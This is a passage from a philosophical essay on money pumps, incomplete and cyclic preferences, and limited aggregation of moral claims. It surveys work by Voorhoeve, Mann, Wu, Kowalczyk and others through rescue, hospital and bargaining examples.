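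Suppose there is a 2/3 chance that their agent will hold A-minus and be offered B, and a 1/3 chance that it will hold B and be offered A. If they both gave up their vetoes, they would end up with B twice as often as before, so Ann might refuse. They therefore agree that Bea will always allow the trade, while Ann will allow it only if a coin lands heads.

| | Chance of A | Chance of A-minus | Chance of B |
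|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| They keep to the agreement | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The chance of B stays the same, and half the chance of A-minus becomes a chance of A. Wentworth and Lorell show that such an agreement is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them.

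The scores from the pizza example show what filling the gap involves. Ann gives A 3 points, A-minus 2 and B 1, while Bea gives B 3, A 2 and A-minus 1. The agreement raises each one's average score from 5/3 to 2, but it also makes the agent behave as if Ann's points counted double. A then scores 8, and A-minus and B score 5 each, so the agent takes A whenever it is available and can flip a coin between the other two. The agent no longer leaves the disagreement unresolved, because it has adopted an exchange rate between Ann's points and Bea's.

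Ann and Bea would have to agree on that rate. With these scores, both gain if Ann gives way with any probability between 1/4 and 1, but Ann wants a low probability and Bea wants a high one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining could break down and that the parties might expect different offers. They also point out that the subagents in their model, oddly, ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract.

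Thornley replies that the committee loses out because it vetoes one trade at a time, which an agent with incomplete preferences need not do. If the agent can see that B leads to A, the Caprice Rule already requires it to make both swaps. If it can't, it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth objected that real agents often have some idea of what they may be offered but don't know which offers will come. Ann and Bea's agent is in that position, but it can still apply the Caprice Rule if it compares whole policies before it learns which situation it is in. It will then reject the policy of always using both vetoes, because both principals expect to do better under the agreement. The rule doesn't determine how often Ann should give way, so the agent can avoid the waste without deciding whose interests count for more. Once it picks a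 policy, its choices in these two situations will fit some exchange rate, as Wentworth and Lorell predict. If it plans more of its future business together, a single rate will have to fit more of its choices.

### When a coin decides

The agreement relies on Ann and Bea judging gambles by their average scores. Harvey Lederman shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that this way of judging causes a problem for incomplete preferences. In Dora and Evan's search for a holiday house, suppose again that each of them gives the lake 4 points out of 10. A coin toss between the sea and the mountains offers each an even chance of 10 points or none, which averages 5, so both prefer it to the lake. An agent who follows their shared preferences will therefore prefer the toss too, even though it prefers neither possible result to the lake, since Evan would rather have the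 lake than the sea and Dora would rather have it than the mountains.

The agent thus prefers a gamble to the lake without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to the lake, which violates Lederman's Negative Dominance principle. He proves that this principle conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence when an agent's preferences have enough gaps. Under Independence, an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y if the two gambles are otherwise identical. Lederman would keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence.

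That may be right for one person who is torn between two ways of valuing houses and knows that either result of the toss will leave them just as torn. But Dora and Evan can each ask for the toss beforehand, which gives their agent a reason to toss the coin even though it can't say that either house is better than the lake.

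## Can fairness between claimants justify cyclic or menu-dependent choices?

Dora and Evan have about the same amount at stake in the choice of a holiday house, so a coin toss treats them fairly. But a hospital manager often has to choose between people who have very different amounts at stake. Many people think the manager should let one patient die if that would save enough others from paraplegia, but few think the manager should let one patient die to spare others a headache, however many of them there are. Limited aggregation fits both judgements. On this view, smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

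*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and 4% would let large enough numbers outweigh it in both. The sample was not representative, but the view clearly appeals to people beyond the few philosophers who have defended it in print.

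### Which claims count?

Voorhoeve (2014) proposed and defended the best-known version, Aggregate Relevant Claims, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Two claims compete if the manager cannot satisfy both. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim it competes with. The manager should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

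To decide whether a weaker claim counts against a stronger one, Voorhoeve asks whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put themselves first. People may use their own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic rather than to save a stranger's life, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. So claims to avoid paraplegia count against a claim to be saved from death, and claims to avoid headaches do not.

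The philosopher John Halstead objects that this test combines two conflicting theories just to get the answers we wanted. Voorhoeve replies that the test comes from looking at the choice from each person's position in turn, which people who refuse to just add up claims already think we should do. Even someone with a headache ought to want the manager to save the life, so from their position there is no conflict to settle.

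### One life, a hundred injuries, a million headaches

In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann (2022) discusses a manager who can do only one of three things: save one person from an early death (A), 100 people from serious injury (B) or a million people from headaches (C). Headaches are relevant to serious injuries, and serious injuries to death, but headaches are not relevant to death. For illustration, Mann gives a claim against death a strength of 100, a claim against serious injury 10 and a claim against a headache 0.1.

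| Choice between | Claims that count | Totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Death and injuries | 100 against 1,000 | B |
| B and C | Injuries and headaches | 1,000 against 100,000 | C |
| A and C | Death only | 100 against 0 | A |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. A manager who always added up every claim would rank C first, then B, then A, and so avoid the cycle. A manager who always met the strongest claim would also avoid it, by ranking them in the reverse order. The cycle arises only for someone who adds up claims in some cases but not in others.

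When all three options are available, the headaches compete with a life, so they don't count. B then has 1,000 points to A's 100, and Voorhoeve's rule picks B. But if A is removed, the headaches count again and the rule picks C. This breaks contraction consistency, because B can be chosen from the full menu but not from the smaller one. The three-line proof about cyclic choices applies to any rule that gives the three results in the table and always chooses something, so the problem doesn't depend on the details of Voorhoeve's rule.

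Voorhoeve thinks the breach is acceptable because taking A off the menu changes what it means to choose C. Curing headaches while letting someone die whom one could have saved is a different act from curing headaches when nobody could have saved that person. Redescribing the options this way did not help Mr S, who could cite only a missed bargain, but the manager can cite a patient who died and who could have demanded an explanation.

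### Why should an option matter if nobody will choose it?

Halstead, Alastair Norcross and Derek Parfit all found this dependence on the menu hard to accept. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether the hospital can save the dying patient. The manager should treat the injuries if it can and cure the headaches if it can't, and so ought to make some effort to find out, even though the patient will die either way. It is also puzzling that respect for the patient should require the manager to help the injured people instead of those with headaches, and not to help the patient.

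Voorhoeve answers with an example about a spare room. You could take in an asylum seeker for a few months, but this would be more than duty requires, so you decide to keep living alone. Then a friend writes to ask for the long visit you once promised in return for a similar stay. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. Since you must now give up your privacy either way, you would rather do the greater good, so you take in the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what you ought to do even though you never grant it, so if you had lost the email and forgotten what your friend wanted, you would have to look for it.

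The example shows that an option can rule out another without being chosen. It also suggests that the manager can show respect for the patient by using the money for a purpose that the patient's family might accept. They might accept that it was used to prevent a hundred serious injuries, just as the friend might accept that you gave the room to someone who needed it more, but they would not accept that it was used to cure headaches.

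### When one option expires before the others

Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's principle has two problems because it requires cyclic choices, and that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them fails. Privitera draws on the money-pump argument and adds that, if morality can require people to make some sacrifice to do the right thing, the principle will sometimes require them to make unnecessary sacrifices.

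The manager can avoid losing money in the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the manager is about to cure the headaches and receives three offers in this order: to keep that plan for $25, to switch to the injuries, and to switch to the dying patient. The manager can do what Ahmed thought Mr S could do, and consider every option still available. Voorhoeve's rule then picks the injuries, so the manager refuses to pay and accepts the next offer.

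The rule can lead to a bad outcome when one option expires before the others. Suppose surgeons must operate on the dying patient this morning or not at all, while the choice between the injuries and the headaches can wait until the afternoon. In the morning, the manager follows the rule and chooses the injuries, so the operation is cancelled. By the afternoon, only the injuries and the headaches are left, and under the rule the manager must now choose the headaches. The hospital has let a patient die and cured headaches, which limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

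A manager who foresees this will operate in the morning, preferring to save a life rather than cure headaches. A hundred people will then suffer serious injuries that the manager would have preferred to prevent. If someone offers at dawn to commit the hospital to treating the injuries for a fee of $25, the manager will pay, because the manager prefers preventing the injuries to saving the life. But the manager could have prevented the injuries for free by cancelling the operation and treating them in the afternoon.

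The manager can avoid both the fee and the bad result by remembering that the operation was cancelled for the sake of the injured people, and should therefore treat the headaches as ruled out for the rest of the day. This violates decision-tree separability, as did the policies that protected Ann and Bea's agent, and for a similar reason. The manager has to justify the morning's and afternoon's decisions together. If the patient had died before the manager could decide anything, there would be no decision to justify to the family, and the headaches would count.

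### A policy that is worse for everyone

A manager with a good memory still has to deal with uncertainty. In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) describes a captain who carries medicine to one of three islands. Without the medicine, the only person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm, and losing an arm is relevant to dying, but losing a finger is not relevant to dying. The ship is in fog between two of the islands, and the captain doesn't know which two. The people on the farther island would have a stressful wait.

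| Equally likely positions | Nearer island | Farther island | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B, the farther |
| 2 | B | C | C, the farther |
| 3 | C | A | A, the farther |

Wherever the ship is, the captain ought to head for the farther island, so it seems the captain should do so without waiting for the fog to lift. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever island the captain heads for, and those on the nearer island don't have to wait. Heading for the farther island therefore gives every islander a worse prospect. Kowalczyk remarks that if the islanders were rational and self-interested, they would all vote for another captain.

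This is a more serious problem than the wasted $25, because the people who lose are the ones whose claims the captain was trying to respect. A better rule for choosing among three options would not help, since the captain can only ever reach two islands. Kowalczyk points out that defenders of limited aggregation must either compare people's prospects and head for the nearer island, or compare what would happen in each possible position and head for the farther one.

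Comparing prospects seems better while the fog lasts, because the captain can then give everyone the same explanation. But suppose the fog lifts when the captain is next to island C, with island A still within reach. Keeping to the plan would mean saving fingers on C while someone on A dies. The captain could tell that person that the plan had given them the same chance of rescue as everyone else, without the wait. This is true, but limited aggregation was motivated by the thought that such a person deserves a better answer.

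### Can a claim count against one option and not another?

Mann accepts that Voorhoeve's rule is not inconsistent, but argues that it gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose the manager can save one life (A), save 1,000 people from serious injury (B), or save 999 people from serious injury and a million from headaches (C). Even if we ignore the headaches, C beats A by 9,990 points to 100. C also beats B, because the million headaches easily outweigh one more injury. C should therefore win. But under Voorhoeve's rule, the headaches don't count when a life is at stake in A, so B wins by 10,000 to 9,990.

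The rule now breaks expansion consistency as well as contraction consistency, because it chooses C over A and C over B but rejects C when all three are available. The excuse that worked in the earlier case is also much weaker here. The dying patient could complain in that case that the manager had only headaches to weigh against a life. Now the 999 serious injuries are enough to answer that complaint, and the patient gains nothing if the manager then ignores the headaches when choosing between B and C.

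Mann traces the mistake to what she calls global relevance, the view that a claim counts against every other option on the menu or against none. She proposes that claims count only in comparisons between two options. A headache can then be a reason to choose C over B without being a reason to choose C over A.

Comparing options in pairs also makes it clear how strong each claim is. Suppose well-being runs from 0 for death to 100 for full health, and the manager has these options:

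| Option | One patient | Each of a million others |
|---|---|---|
| Save the patient | 100 | 99, with a headache |
| Cure the headaches | 0 | 100 |
| Let everyone die | 0 | 0 |

Without the last option, which nobody would choose, the manager should save the patient. But if we measure claims from the worst that could happen to each person, the last option gives each of the million others a claim worth 100 points to have their headache cured. These claims are as strong as the patient's, so they are relevant. Curing the headaches then satisfies claims worth 100 million points, and saving the patient satisfies claims worth 99,000,100, so adding the last option would lead the manager to let the patient die.

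Measuring each claim in steps, from one possible level of well-being to the next, gives the right answer here but fails if the manager could also restore the patient to any level between 1 and 99. The claim to life would then divide into a hundred small claims, each no stronger than a claim to be spared a headache, and a million headaches would outweigh them. Mann also finds counterexamples to a third measure, which counts how far people fall short of the best they could have had. These problems don't arise with only two options, because each person then has at most two possible levels of well-being.

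### What to do about the cycle

Comparing options in pairs does not tell the manager how to choose among one life, 100 injuries and a million headaches, since each option loses to another. Mann compares this to a boxing tournament in which each of three boxers has won one fight and lost one. If one lost by a knockout and the others lost narrowly on points, we might rule out the boxer who was knocked out, even though boxers fight only in pairs.

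Her rule is to choose an undefeated option if there is one. If there is none, the manager should ask how strong the case is for each option against the option that beats it.

| Option | Beaten by | What counts in its favour there |
|---|---|---|
| A: one life | B | One life, worth 100 |
| B: 100 injuries | C | 100 injuries, worth 1,000 |
| C: a million headaches | A | Nothing |

Mann's rule therefore chooses B. If an option loses to several others in a cycle, the manager should look at the comparison in which it has least in its favour.

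Looking at the margins of defeat, which might seem more natural, gives a result that Mann thinks clearly wrong. B beats A by 900 points and C beats B by 99,000, but A beats C by only 100, because one life is all that counts on either side. C has the narrowest defeat and the largest victory, so the manager would cure the headaches.

Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, surveys several formal versions of the view that harms can add up only when they are close enough to each other, shows their problems, and proposes a new version. On Mann's account, Brown's rule lets the manager choose any option in a cycle. Brown argues that the three options are on a par, since each beats one and loses to one. He also holds that if an option is permissible, so is any option that does at least as well against it in a pair, so if the manager may choose one option in a cycle, the manager may choose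 any of them. Mann replies that curing the headaches is just as wrong here as it was when the only alternative was saving the life.

| Rule | One life, 100 injuries, or a million headaches | One life, 1,000 injuries, or 999 injuries and a million headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhoeve | The 100 injuries | The 1,000 injuries |
| Mann | The 100 injuries | The 999 injuries and the headaches |
| Brown | Any of the three | The 999 injuries and the headaches |

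All three rules necessarily break contraction consistency in the first of these cases. Mann's rule would also let the manager cancel the operation in the morning and end up curing headaches in the afternoon, unless it took account of what the manager had passed up. Brown's rule permits that outcome from the start, so the manager would have nothing to regret, but permitting it gives up much of what made limited aggregation attractive.

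Mann's account explains better than Voorhoeve's why the breach might be fair. When the manager can still save the patient, anyone who wants the headaches cured has to justify this to the patient and can't. When nobody can save the patient, they only have to justify it to the people facing injury. The headaches count for just as much against the injuries in both cases, but the manager has to answer to different people.

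### Is the middle position stable?

The cycle would disappear if small claims always added up, or if they never did. In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Wu argues that we have to choose one or the other. Suppose a stagehand collapses just before an opera. It seems that the theatre should stop to help, however many people have to wait a few minutes. Wu then asks how much it would matter if an unimaginably large audience had to wait a few minutes only because the stage manager was chatting.

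If the delay matters enormously, we are badly mistaken in feeling that it is trivial, and we have little reason to trust our feeling that the stagehand should come first whatever the numbers. We should then probably add up claims in every case. If the delay matters very little, the best explanation is that small burdens on different people never add up, since there is no stronger claim here to prevent them from doing so. Wu finds it baffling to say that the delay's importance depends on the alternatives. A leak under the sink matters more than a wobbly table, even if the table is easy to fix and the leak is too expensive and dangerous to repair.

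Wu prefers the view that burdens on different people never add up, and supports it with a comparison from the philosopher John Taurek. Two people have a combined weight, but if one runs a hundred metres in 19 seconds and the other in 20, they have no combined sprinting ability to compare with Usain Bolt's. Curiosity doesn't add up across people either. Wu suggests that the moral importance of what happens to someone is more like curiosity than weight, because it depends on complex features of that person's point of view. Wu still wants to explain why a city should build a playground where more children will use it, so the theory is more than a rule to meet the strongest claim.

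A defender of limited aggregation can decline to say how much the delay matters in itself. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, treats the view as a theory of what we ought to do and sets aside how good or bad the results are. The hospital manager could admit that a million headaches are very bad and still say that nobody with a headache is entitled to relief if it means that someone else dies. This reply works only if we can trust our judgements about what to do more than our judgements about how much things matter. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, defends our judgements about what to do against the charge that vast numbers make them unreliable. Wu admits that the argument against the middle position is quick, but has at least shown that defenders of that position need a defence like Mann's.

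### Two parties and an arbitrator

Fairness can make a choice depend on the menu even when there are only two parties. Suppose Dora and Evan have the use of a workshop for one day and ask an arbitrator to divide the time. If the arbitrator makes no decision, neither can use it. Each values every hour equally, so we can measure their gains by their shares of the day, x for Dora and y for Evan.

In 1950, John Nash proposed solving bargaining problems by choosing the outcome with the largest product of gains, here x times y. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain, with that fraction as large as possible. If either party could have the whole day, both solutions give each of them half.

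Now suppose that Evan can gain at most half a day.

| | Nash | Kalai and Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Either could have the whole day | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Evan can gain at most half | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |

On the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Evan's gain must now be half of Dora's, because the most he could gain is half of what she could. Since x + x/2 = 1, Dora gets two-thirds of the day and Evan gets one-third, which gives each of them two-thirds of their maximum. An equal division is still possible, but the arbitrator no longer chooses it, so the solution violates contraction consistency. Nash's solution always satisfies contraction consistency because it ranks all divisions by a single number, and the top division stays on top when others are removed.

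Evan has a reasonable complaint about the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The cap removed only divisions that would have given him more than half, and he was never going to get those. Dora would also have a reason to arrange such a cap, since it would move a sixth of the day from him to her.

But Nash's solution can make someone worse off when their opportunities improve. Suppose Dora and Evan can gain 3/4 each by sharing tools, or one of them can gain 1 and the other nothing. They can also have any mixture of the available results. Both solutions give them 3/4 each. They then acquire a machine that also lets Dora gain 1 while Evan gains 0.7. For any given gain to Dora, Evan can now gain at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7), because the product of the gains rises from 0.5625 to 0.7. Evan's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them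 about 0.77. Kalai and Smorodinsky designed it to prevent such losses, and gave up contraction consistency to do so.

To decide which solution treats Evan fairly, the arbitrator needs to know why he can gain only half a day. If he has only half a day's work to do, an equal division would give him all the time he could use and Dora only half of what she could use, so she can fairly ask for more. But if he has as much work as Dora and the landlord has banned him from the building after noon, he still needs the time as much as he did before, and it would be unfair to cut his share because of the ban. The possible gains are the same in both cases, so each formula gives the same division in both. An arbitrator who asks about the work could reasonably give Evan a third of the day in the first case and half in the second.

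## Must choices made for different people on different days add up?

The arbitrator could hear Dora and Evan together before dividing the day, but a steward who works for one person at a time has to decide without hearing the others. Suppose the steward, like the broker, acts for Ann on Monday, Bea on Tuesday and Cal on Wednesday. Ann ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, Bea ranks them B, C, A, and Cal ranks them C, A, B. The steward then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which forms a cycle.

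### Three purses or one

Suppose each client has their own holding and their own money. Ann starts the week with B, Bea with C and Cal with A, and each pays a trader $25 to exchange what they have for their favourite. The holdings have changed hands, and each client is glad to have paid. Yet the steward's books show one A, one B and one C at both the start and the end of the week, with $75 less at the end. They resemble the accounts of Jones, who paid to swap three pints of ice cream for the same three pints.

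The steward could have done better, though. Ann wanted Cal's A, Bea wanted Ann's B, and Cal wanted Bea's C, so they could have swapped holdings for free. A good steward would look across the three accounts for such swaps. But the cycle did not cause the waste. If the three had been buying from a shop, the steward would have made the same choices between pairs, and no money could have been saved.

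Now suppose they share one holding, A, and one purse. A trader makes the offers in the Upfront Money Pump, one a day, and stops as soon as the steward accepts one. Each day the steward does what that day's client wants, and everyone knows the offers and the rankings in advance.

| Day and client | Offer | If the steward refuses, they expect | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Ann | Keep A for $25 (A-minus) | B | Accept |
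| Tuesday, Bea | Take B | C | Accept |
| Wednesday, Cal | Take C | A | Accept |

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the money pump for one person, but it works just as well when each choice follows a different client's preference. Cal would take C on Wednesday, so Bea would take B on Tuesday. Ann therefore has the steward pay $25 on Monday. The trader then leaves, so Bea and Cal never get to choose. All three end up with A-minus, although they all prefer A.

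The steward pays in four of the six possible orders of the clients. The group keeps its money only if the steward acts for Bea, who likes A-minus least, on Monday. A loss is possible even with two clients: if the trader offers only A-minus on Monday and C on Wednesday, Ann will pay to stop Cal from taking C.

### Who should have stopped the payment?

Ann did the best she could on her day, since refusing would have led to B, which she likes less than A-minus. Bea and Cal have not chosen anything. Bea can fairly object that she paid a third of the fee for the outcome she likes least. Charging Ann the whole $25 would answer that objection, but it would not prevent the loss if Ann would pay more than $25 to avoid B.

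Unlike any single voter, the steward could carry out a plan to refuse every offer, because the steward makes every refusal. But the steward may not meet the other condition in Gustafsson's case against Mr S, which is wanting the same things throughout. A steward who wants only what the day's client wants does not meet it.

Some stewards do meet it. Gustafsson mentions a dedicated democrat who prefers one option to another whenever most people do. With these three clients, such a steward would have cyclic preferences of their own and keep them all week. If this steward also cares about the purse, they are in the same position as Mr S.

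A steward whose job is to look after the shared property for all three also has a steady aim, and paying for what the clients could have kept for free seems to defeat it. But a simple duty not to waste their money is hard to carry out. Suppose the steward refuses to pay on Monday and follows instructions after that. Bea then takes B on Tuesday. B is not Pareto-dominated, because it is Bea's favourite, but Ann and Cal would both have preferred A-minus. Ann can complain that the steward saved her a third of $25 but lost her something worth more. The only outcome that all three prefer to A-minus is A, and to keep A the steward must turn down B on Bea's day and C on Cal's.

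Bea and Cal have a reason to authorise this on Sunday. They would give up their say over the holding, but without the authorisation Ann's payment would end the trading before their days came, and with it the group keeps $25. Cal will still want to take C on Wednesday, but the steward can reply that one client cannot cancel an instruction from all three. So if the steward has this authority, or could have asked for it, a duty to all three rules out the payment. If the clients heard a clear warning on Sunday and still insisted that each should have full control for a day, the fault lies only in the terms they chose.

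### A billion small risks

The steward can explain each choice by pointing to the client who asked for it, but people who follow their own moral views from one day to the next cannot. Someone who accepts limited aggregation, for example, would not let one person die to spare others from headaches, however many others there were. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argued from cases involving risk that no view of this kind can be adequate.

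Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out Horton's argument in three cases, with "a zillion" people where a billion will do:

1. You can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody else will die. It seems that you should snap. People take small risks with others' lives whenever they drive to the shop to get someone aspirin.
2. You can cure a billion headaches by snapping your fingers, but one person, picked at random from a billion others, will die. A believer in limited aggregation thinks you must not snap.
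3. You walk down a corridor past a billion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person one ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and if anyone holds it, that person dies.

Pressing any one button seems just like snapping in the first case, so you should press it. But if you press them all, you cure a billion headaches and kill one person, as in the second case.

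Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, had found a similar conflict in cases where the person who runs the risk is the one whose headache you cure. If you took a billion independent one-in-a-billion risks, the chance of at least one death would be about 63%, whereas the lottery in the corridor makes a death certain.

One response is to judge a policy by each person's prospects. Before the draw, everyone with a ticket has only a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, which gives them a weaker claim than someone with a headache. On this approach, you may press every button, and you may also snap in the second case. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, describes a case that makes this hard to accept. Suppose rescuers know that one miner from a large group is trapped, but not which one. Each miner's claim to a rescue is then very weak, so curing enough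 sore throats might seem to matter more, even though someone will certainly die without a rescue.

The alternative is to consider the claims people would have in each possible outcome. We then have to decide whether a claim to life in one outcome can stop sore throats from counting in another. Steuwer finds neither answer plausible, and takes this as a reason to judge by prospects. Kowalczyk's captain faced a similar choice in the fog.

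### Six islands and three days

Wu gives a case without any risk. Suppose that under limited aggregation, 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer knows in advance that on each of three days she can reach only one of two islands. Different people live on each of the six islands.

| Day | One island | The other island | The rescuer saves |
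|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |
| Total | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | The smaller total |

The rescuer could have saved twice as many lives, arms and fingers by going to the other island each day. If the rescuer had to choose once between the two totals, any plausible form of limited aggregation would favour the larger one.

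This resembles the loss in a money pump, where paying the trader left Ann, Bea and Cal all worse off than if the steward had refused every offer. But here, nobody whom the rescuer saves would be better off under the other plan, and the person who survives on Wednesday would be dead. The smaller total is therefore Pareto-dominated only if we treat the people saved as interchangeable.

That is natural from one point of view. In all, three people may die, 120 may lose an arm and 4,800 may lose a finger. Someone who knew which harm they faced, but not which island they were on, would have a one-in-three chance of rescue under the daily policy and a two-in-three chance under the other plan, whichever harm it was. So if nobody knew their island, everyone would want the rescuer to follow the other plan. But once people know where they live, those on the islands that do better under the daily policy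 will want the rescuer to keep to it.

### How do single choices build up to an outcome?

Wu finds three principles in arguments like Horton's:

1. If you may do something in a one-off choice, you may also do it when that choice comes up in a series, as long as your other choices do not change its effects.
2. If you may make each choice in a series of pairwise choices, you may make all of them.
3. If you may make a series of choices rather than the opposite series, you may choose its total outcome over the total outcome of the opposite series in a single decision.

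Each principle is plausible. But together they imply that if the rescuer may save the 40 arms, the 1,600 fingers and the one life when each choice stands alone, the rescuer may also choose the smaller total over the larger in a single decision. Limited aggregation does not allow that, so its defenders must reject at least one principle.

The principles can also be about what you must do. One version is that if you must make each choice, you must make the whole series. A weaker version is only that if you must make each choice, you may make the whole series. All of these versions conflict with limited aggregation in the same way. Wu argues that each also conflicts with something else people believe.

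The version about permissions fails for people who can't rank coffee against tea. Suppose you choose between coffee with a dollar and plain tea on Monday, and between tea with a dollar and plain coffee on Tuesday. If you have no preference between the drinks even when one comes with a dollar, you are permitted to take the plain tea and then the plain coffee. But you would never choose that pair of drinks over the same pair with two dollars. Ann and Bea's agent avoided a loss like this by remembering what it had passed up.

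The version about duties would require heroic sacrifices. It seems you must accept one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it. But 1.6 billion such seconds add up to about fifty years of great pain, and morality does not seem to demand that.

The cautious version is harder to refute. In Wu's example, which resembles the self-torturer case, a person must accept each tiny increase in pain for $10,000 but must not choose agony and $10 million over no pain and no money. A critic can answer that these judgements form a cycle of the disputed kind. Wu grants that cyclic preferences are more controversial than limited aggregation, so an opponent can reject both and keep the cautious version. Wu then asks what principled reason the opponent could have for keeping this version and dropping the others.

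### One day at a time, or the whole plan?

Wu thinks all the versions fail because they mix two perspectives on choices over time. From the immediate perspective, a person compares the effects of each option they have now, including any effects on later options. From the planning perspective, they compare the outcomes of every series of choices open to them and follow a series that leads to one of the best outcomes. The first principle makes sense from the immediate perspective, the third from the planning perspective, and the second from both. To use all three, we have to assume that both perspectives govern the same choice.

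We seldom notice this assumption in everyday life. If a person's pairwise choices are transitive and finite in number, the two perspectives permit the same courses of action. Wu suggests that we find all three principles attractive because we never have to pick a perspective in ordinary cases.

Limited aggregation can work with either perspective. From the immediate perspective, the people at risk on Wednesday give the rescuer no reason to act on Monday, because nothing the rescuer does on Monday will affect them or the chance to help them. Wu compares the rescuer to a person who will be able to make David Attenborough's lunch tastier next Sunday by snapping their fingers, and who has no reason to do anything about the lunch before then. So on Monday the rescuer weighs only the 2 lives and the 40 arms, and saves the arms.

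From the planning perspective, the rescuer should save the 2 lives on Monday, the 80 arms on Tuesday and the 3,200 fingers on Wednesday. This requires future people to matter to a choice that does not affect them, and Wu thinks they sometimes can. Suppose a friend who hates nature documentaries asks you on Monday to promise not to snap on Sunday. You could still improve the lunch after promising, but Attenborough's enjoyment seems a reason not to promise.

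Horton objects to both perspectives. Suppose the rescuer could also secure either total at once on Monday. A rescuer who takes the immediate perspective would then choose the larger total, but without that option would go on to save the smaller one. It is strange that having to act on three separate days should matter so much. Now suppose the rescuer has a weak heart and may die after the first choice. On the planning perspective, the rescuer should save the 40 arms if Monday's choice will be the last, and the 2 lives if two more choices will follow. It is strange that whom to save should depend on the rescuer's health.

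Wu replies that each objection takes the other perspective for granted, so defenders of limited aggregation should pick one perspective. But someone who finds both objections convincing has reason to think both perspectives apply, even in this unusual case. A person who always adds up claims can accept both perspectives, because for them the two never conflict.

### The case for adding up

The example of a rescue service that gives its crews their orders on Sunday shows the appeal of the principles. The service has to choose once between the two totals, so under limited aggregation it should order the crews to save the larger one. But each crew that follows the same view will think its order for the day is wrong. The service and its crews will then disagree about what to do even though they agree about morality and the facts.

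Who gets help can also depend on the schedule. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes four groups of patients. Without treatment, one person will die, 100 will become paraplegic, 5 will lose a limb and 1,000 will lose a finger. Saving 4 limbs matters as much as saving a life, and saving 4 fingers matters as much as preventing one case of paraplegia, but fingers do not count against a life. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two groups each day.

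| First day | Second day | Groups the hospital treats |
|---|---|---|
| Death or 5 limbs | 100 paraplegias or 1,000 fingers | The limbs and the fingers |
| Death or 1,000 fingers | 100 paraplegias or 5 limbs | The death and the paraplegias |

Whoever draws up the schedule can decide whether the dying patient lives. The hospital also helps a different pair of groups under each schedule, so if it had to choose once between the two pairs, its choice would contradict one of the schedules. Hart concludes that every form of limited aggregation must sometimes reject a combination of winners in favour of a combination of losers.

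He does not find this devastating. A football team can win even if each player is worse than their opposite number, because the players work well together. Claims can interact too, since saving the fingers stops counting when the hospital could save a life instead. This explains why a combined choice can differ from separate ones, but patients who lose their treatment because of how an administrator paired them still have the same complaint as the councillor who lost the park.

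The principles are less convincing when we consider what the rescuer could tell each islander. Under the larger plan, the person who dies on Wednesday will ask why 3,200 fingers mattered more than their life. The rescuer can mention two people who survived on Monday, but they are strangers who live elsewhere. Ann and Bea's agent, by contrast, had to justify both its swaps to the same two people. Wu similarly suggests that the planning perspective may govern choices that affect the same person several times, and the immediate perspective those that affect each person only once.

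This suggestion needs a qualification, because an agreement made in advance can give people a shared stake in choices that affect them separately, as the Sunday instruction from Ann, Bea and Cal did. If all the islanders had paid for the rescue service before they knew where they would live, they would have wanted the plan with the two-in-three chance. The rescuer could then remind the person on Wednesday that they had chosen this plan because it gave them a better chance.

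### Does rationality apply to lives or to moments?

If the only standards that bind a person are those that apply at a single moment, nobody has to make their choices add up, whether they act for themselves or for others. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends a view like this about belief. He holds that what you ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what you believe at other times, and that you should treat your own past and future opinions as you treat other people's. In MIT's *Using reason, again and again*, he says that what is rational or irrational is "the time slice, not the temporally extended person". A time slice is a person as they are at one moment.

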